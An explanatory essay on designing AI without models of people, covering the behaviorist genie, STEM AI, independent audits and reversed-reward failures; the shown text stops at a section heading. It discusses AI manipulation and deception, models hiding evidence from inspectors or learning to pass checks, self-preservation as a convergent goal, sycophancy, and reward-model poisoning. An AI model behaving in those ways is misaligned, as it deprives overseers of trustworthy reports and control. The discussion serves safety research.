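# AI systems built without models of people: protection against manipulation, and blindness to harm

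## What it means for an AI system to model people

An AI system models people when something inside it lets it predict where they are, what they will do, what they believe or want, or how they will judge a piece of work. Today's language models do this well because developers train them on text that people wrote. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems that do it badly or not at all. They argue that a system with no understanding of human psychology would struggle to manipulate anyone. Critics reply that such a system could not tell when it was about to hurt someone, and they doubt that anyone could keep a useful system ignorant of people.

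A small simulation in *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) shows how the two concerns are connected. A robot is cooking a meal in a kitchen with a wet floor. A person in the kitchen cannot see the water but can see a "Wet Floor" sign, and the robot's quickest route runs over that sign. A robot that ignores the person knocks the sign down, and the person slips. A robot that considers the person but assumes they can see everything also knocks it down because, as the same researchers' workshop paper *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* explains, someone who could see the water would not need a sign. Only a robot that accounts for what the person can and cannot see takes the longer route around the sign.

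A system that knows people rely on wet-floor signs, and will assume a floor is dry without one, can put out a sign to prevent a fall. Someone who wanted a person to fall could use the same knowledge and remove the sign. Much of the knowledge that lets a system mislead people also lets it keep them from harm, so a developer who removes that knowledge gives up both uses.

### A broad definition

The debate takes its vocabulary from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a February 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Kumar and Garrabrant observed that human values are hard to write down, so much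 safety research has the system learn them indirectly, from what people say they prefer, how they behave, or what they approve of. They called any model learned this way a human model, and also used the term for systems that model or imitate other aspects of human thought and behaviour, whether or not the goal is to capture values.

They also roughly distinguished people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. In their usage, human models capture the evaluating procedures, so a system can have an excellent human model and still miss what people want.

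Kumar and Garrabrant were mainly concerned with minds and conduct, but a definition that covers physical harm must also include bodies. A crane controller that can predict where workers will be standing, and what a falling beam would do to them, contains some information about people even if it contains none about their thoughts. In the broad sense, a human model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict people's bodies, behaviour, beliefs, wants or judgements. A blind system is one its developers built with no human model, or only a tightly restricted one.

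### Four layers

The most basic layer of a model of people covers where they are and what injures them, but not their opinions. A self-driving car needs this layer to notice a cyclist and to treat hitting the cyclist as a different kind of event from hitting a cardboard box.

Another layer covers behaviour, or what people will do. In other runs of the kitchen simulation, the person comes in to fetch dishes and tries the second cupboard if they are not in the first. A robot can use this pattern to predict the person's actions without representing anything the person thinks.

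One layer of a model of people represents what they believe and want. For example, someone opens a cupboard because they want a plate and believe the plates are there. Researchers call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others theory of mind. It lets a system predict what people will do in situations where it has no record of anyone's behaviour, and work out which event would change a given belief.

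The last layer is knowledge of how evaluators, the people who judge the system, reach their decisions. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a highly accurate model of whether a human would answer yes or no when asked to approve a described outcome. A bridge-design system that has learned which drawings inspectors tend to pass has this layer, even if it contains nothing about pedestrians. Inspectors have minds like anyone else, but the layer deserves separate treatment because their verdicts decide whether a design goes ahead, and during training such verdicts shape what the system learns.

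The boundaries are not sharp. The robot that Klassen and colleagues built has no explicit representation of human beliefs. It uses estimates of how well the person will fare, given the state of the kitchen and what the person has seen so far. Beliefs enter only through their effect on what the person then does. That was enough to save the wet-floor sign. But, as the researchers point out, the robot has no direct incentive to avoid causing a false belief, only to avoid the losses that follow from one.

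Researchers disagree about whether human modelling is all-or-nothing. Kumar and Garrabrant described it as a "configuration bit" that designers should probably set early, because a human model is worth having only if it is very good. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the subject with Garrabrant in February 2021, preferred a scale from 0 to 10. In the transcript, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, Shah argues that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from.

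A system can have a great deal of one kind of knowledge and none of another, which is visible in the layers but not on a single scale. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but cannot model minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. Such a system could know a great deal about bodies, while a system trained only on abstract puzzles might know nothing about them.

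### Explicit and implicit models

Some human models are explicit, meaning a developer built them on purpose. In the kitchen simulation, the researchers wrote the person's possible courses of action by hand. A company that trains a model to predict which of two answers a customer will prefer has also built an explicit human model.

An implicit human model is information about people that a system picks up from its task, its data or its surroundings without anyone intending it. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of designing a mass transit system for a new city, a task that is hard to state without describing the people who will ride in it. They add that highly abstract work such as puzzle solving still carries some information about the puzzles' designers, especially if they tuned the puzzles to stand in for more obviously human problems.

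Psychologists test theory of mind with false-belief stories, in which a character puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the question is where the character will look. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces how the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answers such questions. The paper reports that one group of attention heads, the components that move information around within a text, tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. A separate group, in later layers of the network, retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared when the outdated representation was a photograph instead of a belief, and in tasks that did not use natural language. In this case, the model answered questions about beliefs using a general mechanism for detecting outdated representations.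 A developer might therefore find no part of the network that deals specifically with people.

### Lacking knowledge and not using it

A system can disregard people because it has no information about them, or because it has the information but no incentive to act on it. Only a system without the information is blind. The difference is easy to miss from outside because both systems act the same way.

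Whether a system lacks knowledge of people or has it but doesn't use it affects both the remedy and the risk. If the system already has the knowledge, changing its objective or training may be enough to make it careful. A system without the knowledge would need to acquire it first, which the withholding proposal is meant to prevent. But unused knowledge carries its own risk, because it remains available for later purposes, including bad ones.

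The kitchen robot example does not separate the two cases. The careless version's reward had no term for the person, and the robot had no other source of information about them. Klassen and colleagues fixed both problems at once by adding to the robot's reward an estimate of how the person would fare.

Language models come closer to having knowledge of people without using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, although small changes to a test's format can upset the result. The survey distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is stating correctly what someone else believes, from functional theory of mind, which is acting accordingly. Models that can do the first do not always do the second. The survey also describes a 2024 experiment on two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which researchers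 found that a model's internal activity distinguishes what a story's protagonist believes from what the reader knows to be true. The representation of the protagonist's belief was less stable, and shifted with changes in wording that should have made no difference. A model like this does represent what people believe, but unreliably.

### Manipulation, deception and side effects

Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting how they think, in ways they would object to if they understood what was happening. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats it as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion supplies facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them, while manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by playing on a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. According to the paper,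 the process of manipulation always does some harm because it subverts a person's ability to decide for themselves, whether or not a harmful outcome follows. The European Union's AI Act prohibits such techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Deception means causing false beliefs in someone because those beliefs serve the system's objective. For Akbulut and colleagues it is a special case of manipulation, and it is deliberate. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception*, leave intention out, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have one. They count a signal as deceptive if three conditions hold:

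- the receiver's resulting action brings the system an actual or potential gain;
- that action is reasonable given what the receiver now believes;
- that belief departs from the system's own.

This separates deception from hallucination, where a model produces nonsense or unfaithful content and gains nothing from anyone's reaction. Read strictly, the last condition means that a deceived person can end up with a true belief if the system was mistaken, an odd consequence that the survey accepts. Because the definition leaves out intention, it also doesn't settle whether a system needs any model of minds to deceive.

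A side effect is a change to the world that the system's objective neither specified nor ruled out. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room because its instructions didn't mention the vase. An epistemic side effect is a side effect on what people know or believe. Klassen and colleagues, who introduced the term, apply it to ignorance and true beliefs as well as false ones. A robot can cause ignorance by moving someone's keys to a place the person doesn't know about. Even a true belief can do damage. In one of their examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells a user that the mall is open, and he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

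The example of the fallen sign illustrates the difference between deception and an epistemic side effect. The person comes to believe falsely that the floor is dry, but the robot benefits only from a shorter walk, not from that belief. If the robot's reward had increased when the person fell, causing the same false belief would have been deception.

### How ordinary training produces human models

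The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge number of examples from across the internet and learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, developers adjust the model, often by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. For work such as mathematics and programming, they also reward answers that can be verified as correct.

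A model already learns a good deal about behaviour and minds in pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story that one of Anthropic's models completed after pre-training alone. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he is after the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda does not know and what David wants. It has to do something similar to predict the next post in a web forum, because the participants have their own goals and temperaments.

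Training on human ratings then adds evaluators to the people an AI system models, because rewarding the system for pleasing raters encourages it to learn what pleases them. Verifiable rewards don't depend on raters' approval, but developers usually apply them to a model already pre-trained on human text. Post-training also doesn't appear to erase what the model learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that the features researchers can identify in a model's internal activity mostly represent similar concepts before and after post-training.

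A language model can acquire a model of people from its training data without anyone deciding to give it one. Preventing this would mean departing from normal practice, starting with the choice of training data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, as one alternative, training an AI in a virtual world that a program generates from rules. They consider this much less likely to produce human models than training on text and video made by people.

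### Three positions

Garrabrant and other supporters of building AI systems without models of people argue that powerful systems of this kind may be considerably easier to make safe, and that researchers have neglected them. Critics argue that such systems are dangerous because they cannot foresee what their actions will do to people. Shah argues that most useful systems will have to model people to some degree, so the effort should go into overseeing how they use those models.

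In Bensinger's transcript, Shah and Garrabrant disagree less than it may seem. Shah accepts that modelling people is "close" to manipulating them. Garrabrant says they are close because an overseer who looks inside a system may one day be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but has no hope of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Shah is much more optimistic about telling honest thoughts from manipulative ones.

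They also disagree about how serious it would be to lose some oversight. Shah thinks it would be a serious loss to go without process-level feedback, which is training feedback on how a system reached its answer, not just on the answer itself. But a system will probably learn about people from such feedback if people provide it, so a developer who insists on keeping a system blind to people may have to give up one of the main tools for checking its reasoning.

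Other disputes are more practical. One is whether a capable system would stay ignorant of people, given how much its task and data reveal about the people behind them. Another is whether a system that knows nothing about people could avoid injuring or misleading them through some general caution, such as disturbing as little as possible. A third is what such a system would be useful for. Shah would like AI steered towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which partly agrees with Garrabrant's view, but their conversation hardly touched on how much useful work a system could do without modelling people.

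## Designs that keep models of people out

Researchers have described at least three ways to build a blind system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed restricting which models of minds the system can form. Hubinger (2020) considered restricting the problems the system trains on in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested a virtual world that would restrict the experience the system learns from.

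### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky described the behaviorist genie on Arbital, probably in 2015. His comment in a debate about genies on the same site is dated 31 December of that year (Yudkowsky 2015). The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "genie" for an AI that carries out people's orders, in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals autonomously. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that each order should be limited in scope, so that the system can finish it with bounded effort and gains nothing by continuing.

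The behaviorist version is the one limited to an approved list of models of minds. Its name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked at a time when scientists frowned on talk of what goes on inside people's heads. The system's grasp of matter and machines might be good enough for it to invent and deploy nanotechnology. The entry gives five aims for the design:

- to avoid "mindcrime" when modelling people, which is Bostrom's term for mistreating minds that exist only as computations, such as a simulated person detailed enough to feel pain;
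- to keep the system from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, which might be hostile;
- to keep it from manipulating its programmers;
- to avoid mindcrime in its own internal processes;
- to make it somewhat harder for the system to improve itself.

Only the aims about simulated people and about programmers concern human beings. The others apply to minds of any kind, including the system's own. A developer who worried only about manipulation could therefore build a less restricted system than Yudkowsky's genie.

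The entry describes two ways to build such a system. In one, the AI can learn freely and may even modify itself, but it detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem of modelling minds, and hands that problem to an approved model. Suppose the AI has to forecast a city's electricity demand. Demand depends on when people cook and go to bed, so making the forecast more accurate would increasingly involve predicting people. The AI would have to detect this and switch to a cruder model, such as a table of past demand by hour and temperature.

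This route needs several things that nobody knew how to build when Yudkowsky wrote. One is a "nonperson predicate", a test that a computation passes only if it is definitely not a person. The test must cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and have no loopholes, yet still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. To avoid mindcrime in the AI's own workings, developers would need a similar test for its subprograms and for any changes it makes to itself.

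These designs also need a reliable way to detect whenever the AI is modelling a human, including when it models any of the many things people only partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the water level below a dam. Excluding models of aliens might be easier. No aliens have been observed, so an AI could probably leave them out without changing the rest of its model of the world, whereas people have affected most of the evidence it will see.

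The AI would also have to keep these restrictions as it modified itself. Arbital calls a lasting restriction of this kind an epistemic exclusion. Its example is an AI that never knows or wants to know what is in your basement, whatever else it learns.

The other route starts with an AI that does not improve itself and whose algorithms its developers already know. The developers would limit its abilities from the start so that it was never very good at modelling people. They would then only have to stop it from building human models elsewhere, such as in a subordinate program. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI studied it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. This works only if nothing gets around the list of approved subjects, even by accident, and it takes constant attention. The entry gives the example of an AI that tries to open a new area of human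 modelling once per second, with a person checking each one by hand.

This second route does not suit present-day neural networks well, because developers train them instead of writing their algorithms. Sahin and colleagues, for example, had to run experiments to find out how one model answers false-belief questions. The detection route suits these networks no better unless researchers can reliably recognise a model of a person inside one.

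A system that cannot predict its users also needs a way to find out what they want, and a genie can ask them. Discussing genies in general, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared asking every time with a "pseudo-genie", which consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. He argued that asking every time avoids prediction errors but quickly becomes impractical, because every medium- or long-term decision needs a human. He also doubted that a system could carry out instructions properly without being able to predict the user about as well as the pseudo-genie does.

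Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He also questioned whether the pseudo-genie was equivalent to the genie, because a person who has answered 99 questions may respond to the next one differently from a person who never saw them because the system only simulated the answers. The burrito example favors the genie, since a customer can order one in a few words and check the result by looking. Christiano's objection is stronger for long projects with many choices.

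Christiano also commented on the behaviorist genie. He thought it deserved little attention because it was so unlikely to matter. It seemed to him so much less effective that people would accept it only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group taking it over, were very well coordinated. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could control except when it started thinking about people. He thought such a fault would suggest a deep problem that would cause trouble in other ways.

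The entry concedes much of this. It calls the restriction very severe, says it would make it harder to teach the AI what even a limited command means, and accepts that most of the work of building a safe genie would remain. Yudkowsky claimed only that the remaining work might be significantly easier. Garrabrant later argued that thoughts about people are easier to spot than manipulative ones, which is one answer to Christiano's second objection.

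### STEM AI

STEM AI, a proposal Evan Hubinger assessed while he was a research fellow at MIRI, aims to avoid modelling humans, a motivation he took from Kumar and Garrabrant. A developer would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside those problems. Hubinger compares the proposal to microscope AI, in which people try to avoid building agents by training a predictive model and then studying its internals to find out what it has learned.

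Hubinger judges each proposal in the paper on four points:

- outer alignment, or whether we would like a system that really did pursue the objective it trained on;
- inner alignment, or whether training would in fact produce a system that pursues that objective;
- training competitiveness, or whether a team that is ahead of its rivals could afford the method without losing its lead;
- performance competitiveness, or whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

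STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment. Hubinger expects that, in the limit, the systems best at solving STEM problems would have convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any final goal. For example, staying switched on and acquiring more computing power would help a system solve equations, but either could bring it into conflict with people, even if the equations had nothing to do with people. A real system might never reach that limit, so Hubinger thinks STEM AI could still be safe overall if developers prevented this sort of optimisation in practice.

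The sandbox's protection depends on inner alignment, which the sandbox does not fully secure. A model that uses only information from inside the sandbox could still create other models that use information from outside it. For instance, if asked to design a better problem-solving algorithm, it might produce a program that learns from any data it can access, including data about people. Hubinger says that all the proposals have trouble extending a safety guarantee from one model to the models it produces, and that this problem is particularly serious for STEM AI.

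Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from doing any optimisation of its own, meaning any internal search for ways to achieve an objective. Or they could allow only "myopic" optimisation, in which the model chooses its output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences. He hopes either condition would be easier to enforce in a system that doesn't model people, partly because modelling an agent such as a person may make a system more likely to become an agent itself.

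The first remedy, a ban on optimisation, could rule out much of what STEM AI is for. Many engineering problems require finding the best design under given constraints, and Hubinger points out in his discussion of microscope AI that a model that can identify the best action in a given situation is probably running some kind of optimisation. Myopia therefore looks like the better fit for engineering work.

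The transparency tools also have weaknesses, which Hubinger discusses in connection with other proposals. If developers inspect a model only after training, it may already be deceptive and hiding the evidence. If they use the inspection as a training signal, the model may learn to pass without meeting the condition the inspection is meant to check. Ignorance of people should make a model worse at fooling its inspectors, but they need the same tools to confirm that it is ignorant. This protection is therefore weakest if the model has already learned about people without anyone noticing.

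How hard a STEM AI is to train depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Hubinger cited progress on theorem proving and protein folding but left the question open. Later success in training models with verifiable rewards does not settle it, because those models had usually learned from human text first, which a true STEM AI could not do.

Confining a system to STEM problems could greatly limit its usefulness. But Hubinger thinks that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. The developers might even gain a decisive lead, which would give them the time and money to align more broadly useful systems.

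According to Hubinger, STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that cannot be used for alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. Its technology could make powerful AI easier to build without making that AI more likely to be safe. Hubinger suggests using the system to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain as software), though he is unsure that this would work. It would also make the sandbox harder to maintain, since a system that designs brain emulations has to learn a good deal about human brains.

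### Training in generated worlds

Kumar and Garrabrant's one-sentence suggestion is less demanding. The AI learns by acting in a procedurally generated world, whose landscapes, objects and tasks come from a program. If a program also does the scoring, the AI can learn without human writing or feedback. This makes models of people unlikely, but the design doesn't forbid them, since it has no list of approved models and no detector.

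Kumar and Garrabrant think some of the technical results from safety methods that normally rely on human feedback might carry over if a purely algorithmic system replaced the human. They mention several such methods, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Hubinger's paper suggests some possible drawbacks of this kind of training. One of his other proposals uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error for rewards, in a rich environment with many agents. He cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek game as an early example. Complex environments can be expensive to run compared with simple language modelling. Designers also have to find a way to reward every ability they want the AI to have, including good decision-making and fine motor control, whereas an AI trained on human text can pick up much of its decision-making by imitation.

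The choice of world also affects what the AI learns about minds. In hide-and-seek, a player does better if it can predict where the other players will look. An AI trained in such a world could acquire a general ability to model agents without encountering a human, and might later apply it to people. Hubinger also warns that agents that learn to cooperate with each other may not cooperate with us, much as we might not cooperate with very different aliens. A world with only one agent would avoid both problems, but the AI would learn nothing about cooperation.

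Whatever world or problem set the AI trains on, someone has to translate a useful task into a precise problem that does not depend on knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant say that humans must do this alone or with the help of systems that do not model humans. Using a language model would be convenient, but it would bring a model of people back into the process.

### What each design removes

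The designs leave different parts of a human model in place, as a comparison with the four layers shows.

| Design | Bodies | Behaviour | Minds | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviorist genie | Kept | Approved models only | Approved models only | Restricted, with a possible exception for programmers' intentions |
| STEM AI | Removed, unless the problems include human biology | Removed | Removed | Removed, apart from clues in the problems |
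| Generated world | Absent unless designers add them | Absent unless designers add it | No human minds, but perhaps a general ability to model agents | Absent if a program does the scoring |

The genie is the most natural candidate for a system that knows about human bodies but not minds, because a body is a material object. A genie that controlled a crane could know what a falling beam does to a person's chest. Predicting where workers will be standing a minute later is harder, because they move for their own reasons. The genie would need an approved model of their behaviour to do this, such as one of typical walking speeds and routes around the site.

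Arbital allows that the genie might have a better model of what its programmers intend than of other people, provided that the model is not good enough for the genie to manipulate them. This exception would help the genie follow orders, but it applies to the people the design is most meant to protect from manipulation.

A STEM AI could study how much force breaks a rib as a problem in mechanics and still fail to recognise that someone is standing under a beam. In a generated world, designers could add fragile, human-shaped figures that move at random, and penalise the AI for hitting them. The AI would learn to avoid the figures without learning why real people move as they do. More realistic movements would prepare it better for a real building site, but would also teach it more about human behaviour.

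### Recent work

Yudkowsky, Hubinger, and Kumar and Garrabrant published designs, not working systems. Some narrow programs contain almost no information about people, but usually because their tasks don't require it. Developers of protein-folding programs, for example, were trying to predict the shapes of proteins, not to exclude information about people. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant complained that practical safety research almost always assumed human models, and that research that avoided them tended to be theoretical.

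Mainstream AI development still relies heavily on human demonstrations and feedback. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one result is sycophancy, where a model panders to its user.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also argues that learning from people is risky, because an AI that learns to continue human text is imitating agents and should be expected to absorb malicious behaviour and human goals such as self-preservation, along with language and reasoning. The paper proposes a safer design called "Scientist AI", which is meant to keep the knowledge of people without the goals. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives a formal safety argument for the part of the design that makes predictions.

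The predictor learns from statements that include information about their context, so that it can distinguish a claim about the world from the fact that somebody made it. If a text expresses a wish for power, the predictor treats the wish as evidence to explain rather than a goal to adopt. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of releasing a prediction, which is meant to keep it from choosing predictions for those effects. Bengio argues that such a system could honestly predict agents and their actions without being an agent itself. Hubinger, however, is concerned that modelling agents makes a system more agent-like.

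The predictor may have all four layers, so it is not a blind system. Bengio's guarantees cover misalignment and agency that arise within the predictor, but they do not prevent someone from making it part of an agent, which could then use everything the predictor has learned about people.

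## The case that a system without human models is safer

People who check an AI system's work usually have to judge it by how good it looks. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that looking good is stronger evidence of quality when the system knew nothing about the people checking. This is their main argument for building AI without human models. Their other arguments mostly concern what a faulty system could do with its knowledge of people.

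### The independent audit

Suppose a team has built an AGI and wants it to design the mass transit system for a new city. The team is not sure that the AGI is safe, but is confident enough to try. It runs the AGI in an isolated sandbox on data for an invented city, and then for stranger ones to see whether the designs stay sensible. The designs do, and they come with supporting arguments and measurements. The team must then decide whether to use the AGI on the real city and build what it proposes.

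Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human approval is better evidence of a good design when the AGI does not model people. If an AGI designing a transport system knows about trains and travel times but not about its reviewers, a design that impresses them probably does so because it is good. An AGI that models the reviewers may instead have found a design that suits their tastes or exploits their blind spots. It is hard to tell which has happened, because the only test is the reviewers' own judgement. If the AGI has no human model, that judgement is an independent audit, meaning a check that the AGI had no information to optimise against.

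Suppose a system with no model of its reviewers produces 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. The reviewers approve every design that looks good to them, which includes 90 of the good designs and 5% of the 900 bad ones, or 45. An approved design is then good with probability 90/135, or about 0.67. If the system has instead learned what pleases reviewers, so that 60% of its bad designs look good, the reviewers approve 540 bad designs along with the same 90 good ones, and the probability falls to 90/630, or about 0.14.

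Both results come from Bayes' rule:

P(good | looks good) = P(looks good | good) × P(good) / P(looks good)

The reviewers recognise good designs as reliably as before, but their approval is now weak evidence that a design is good. A good design used to be 18 times as likely as a bad one to be approved, and is now only 1.5 times as likely.

Kumar and Garrabrant make this case in terms of mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. A system's outputs have more mutual information with the audit if the system models people. They compare the problem to studying for a test. A high score is good evidence that a student knows the material if the student studied it, but weaker evidence if the student practised on past tests, because the student may only have learned how to pass them.

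The illustration assumes that both systems produce the same share of good designs. A system that understood passengers might do better, but its share would have to rise from 10% to about 57% before the reviewers' approval became as reassuring as it was for the blind system. One critic of the essay argued that independent audits help much less than getting the system right in the first place, and that a system's work can't pass an audit at all unless the system has some information about what people want. Another commenter thought transit was an unusually favourable example because reliability and travel time measure quality without reference to anyone's opinion, while human values in general have no such concise measure.

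An early experiment by the AI company OpenAI shows that approval can diverge from quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. People picked the best of several summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the summariser was trained to score well with that second model. The summariser copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

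The researchers had wanted summaries that did more than copy. They suspected that raters had mostly checked for copying because doing so was quick. The copied summaries were usually accurate, so the raters were not simply wrong about the facts, but their approval no longer measured what the researchers cared about.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a blind system does not escape the problem altogether. If reviewers find a flaw in a design, the team will probably reject it, debug the system and try again. Each round removes only the faults that the reviewers notice, so the process drifts towards designs that fool them. In the illustration, a team that runs the blind system once, and gives up if the reviewers reject the design, has a 4.5% chance of building a bad one. If the team keeps trying until a design passes, and its repairs do not improve the designs, the chance rises to 33%.

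They call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it less worrying because human judgement enters only between versions of the system, whereas a human model inside the system can influence every candidate it considers. Even a single run of the system that has learned to please reviewers gives a 54% chance of building a bad design. In the 2019 experiment, the model trained on two million attempts, far more than the number of times a team could debug a system by hand. Those attempts were scored by a model of human choices that had learned from at most 60,000 human judgements.

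Some independence might be possible without blindness to harm. One commenter suggested training many models of what people want, all consistent with the available data, then using half of them to choose a design and the other half to test it. This would help only if the two halves did not share mistakes.

Another commenter showed the value of independence with an example of three safeguards, any one of which can prevent disaster. If each works 60% of the time, at least one will work 94% of the time if they fail independently, but only 60% of the time if they always fail together. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog similarly proposes many "largely-independent lines of defense" for catching misaligned models. A system that can predict how its overseers think might get past several such defences in the same way.

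### Implementation errors

Even a team with a correct theory of safe AGI could make mistakes in the code, so Kumar and Garrabrant want every design close to the intended one to be safe too. They expect a system's behaviour to depend on what it knows, and a bug to change that dependence in unintended ways. If the system knows a great deal about human preferences, the resulting mistakes can involve those preferences. In their toy example, the objective has the wrong sign, so the system seeks what it should avoid.

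*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported a real case a few months after the essay came out. OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue stories in a positive tone, and had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward. According to the paper, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for departing from natural language. Training therefore pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it fluent, and it soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

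The paper's mathematics shows why the output was so bad. In the intended set-up, the best possible model continues a text x with the words y with a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β)

Here ρ is the probability that the original language model gives to those words, r is the learned rating, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the original. Replacing r with −r leaves ρ unchanged, so the text remains natural, but the new model now favours whatever people rate worst. A more accurate r therefore makes the reversed model better at producing what people dislike.

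More recent work shows that training data can also reverse a model's preferences. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied reward models, which score answers by how much people should prefer them. They trained each of two leading reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before this training, the models never preferred harmful advice in tests across eight fields. Afterward, the Llama-based model preferred it in 86% to 97% of pairs from the seven fields it had not trained on. Its score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points, from 83.8. Training on 1,000 medical pairs that rewarded politeness had a much smaller effect, and the model then preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs.

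The reversed model favoured harmful advice by only about 3 points on average, whereas the original had favoured sound advice by about 37. On open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the reversed model still usually preferred the sound answer. Puri and Prakash mislabelled the data on purpose, so their experiment provides little evidence of how often this would happen by accident. But it supports the idea that a small change can turn a model with detailed knowledge of good advice into one that favours bad advice.

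A system without human models would also be dangerous if its objective were reversed. If its task were to design strong bridges, it might design the weakest bridge it could. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes are more likely with human models, because finding those outcomes requires information about people. One critic doubted that a reversed objective would matter much in practice, arguing that it would be catastrophic only if developers built a general-purpose optimiser and gave it a mathematical description of its goal that they could never correct.

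### Near misses on human values

Yudkowsky made a stronger version of the argument in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, more than a year before the essay. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than death, such as an AGI that keeps people alive in torment. He argued that if an AGI contained an exact description of everything people value, one misplaced minus sign could make it pursue the opposite, the worst possible world by human standards. An AGI without that description might still kill everyone, but it would lack the information to work out what people would find worse than death.

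Yudkowsky accepts that a simple fault could turn any AGI powerful enough to save the world into one that destroys it. Most simple goals lead to human extinction if a powerful enough system pursues them without limit, so it is hard to design an AGI that is far from causing extinction. An outcome worse than death is a much smaller target that an AGI would have to aim for specifically, and he thinks designers can and should keep their systems well away from it.

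A decoy in the AGI's values could protect people if the sign of those values flipped, but a working AGI would have a reason to remove it. The decoy is a harmless event that the AGI rates as the worst thing that could happen, such as Yudkowsky's example of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with these papers instead of tormenting people. However, a working AGI would realise that such papers are likely to appear only because its values single them out, so the best way to prevent them would be to build a successor without the decoy.

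He prefers to keep complete human values out of early AGIs, and to have these systems avoid any effect on the world that their operators have not approved. He allows that an AGI might safely learn from examples labelled by people, as long as the labellers give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. The AGI would then learn what to avoid without learning which of those outcomes was worst.

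Readers of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay disagreed about whether an AI that gets human values slightly wrong is worse than one that misses them entirely. The usual example of the second kind is an AI that turns everything into paperclips and kills people because they are in the way. One commenter compared this with an AI that pursues something like happiness but gets it slightly wrong. Such an AI has a reason to keep human brains and work on them, so its failures could resemble torture.

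Another commenter was not convinced, arguing that the paperclip AI would have no qualms about threatening others with suffering, while the near-miss AI might have enough compassion left to refrain, or might anaesthetise the minds it used. The answer depends on which failures are plausible, which this commenter thought very hard to know. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering warns that some near misses could cause astronomical amounts of suffering, and that in some of them, promoting your values more successfully could make the future worse by those same values. Neither side had evidence from systems remotely powerful enough to settle the question.

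### Threats by third parties

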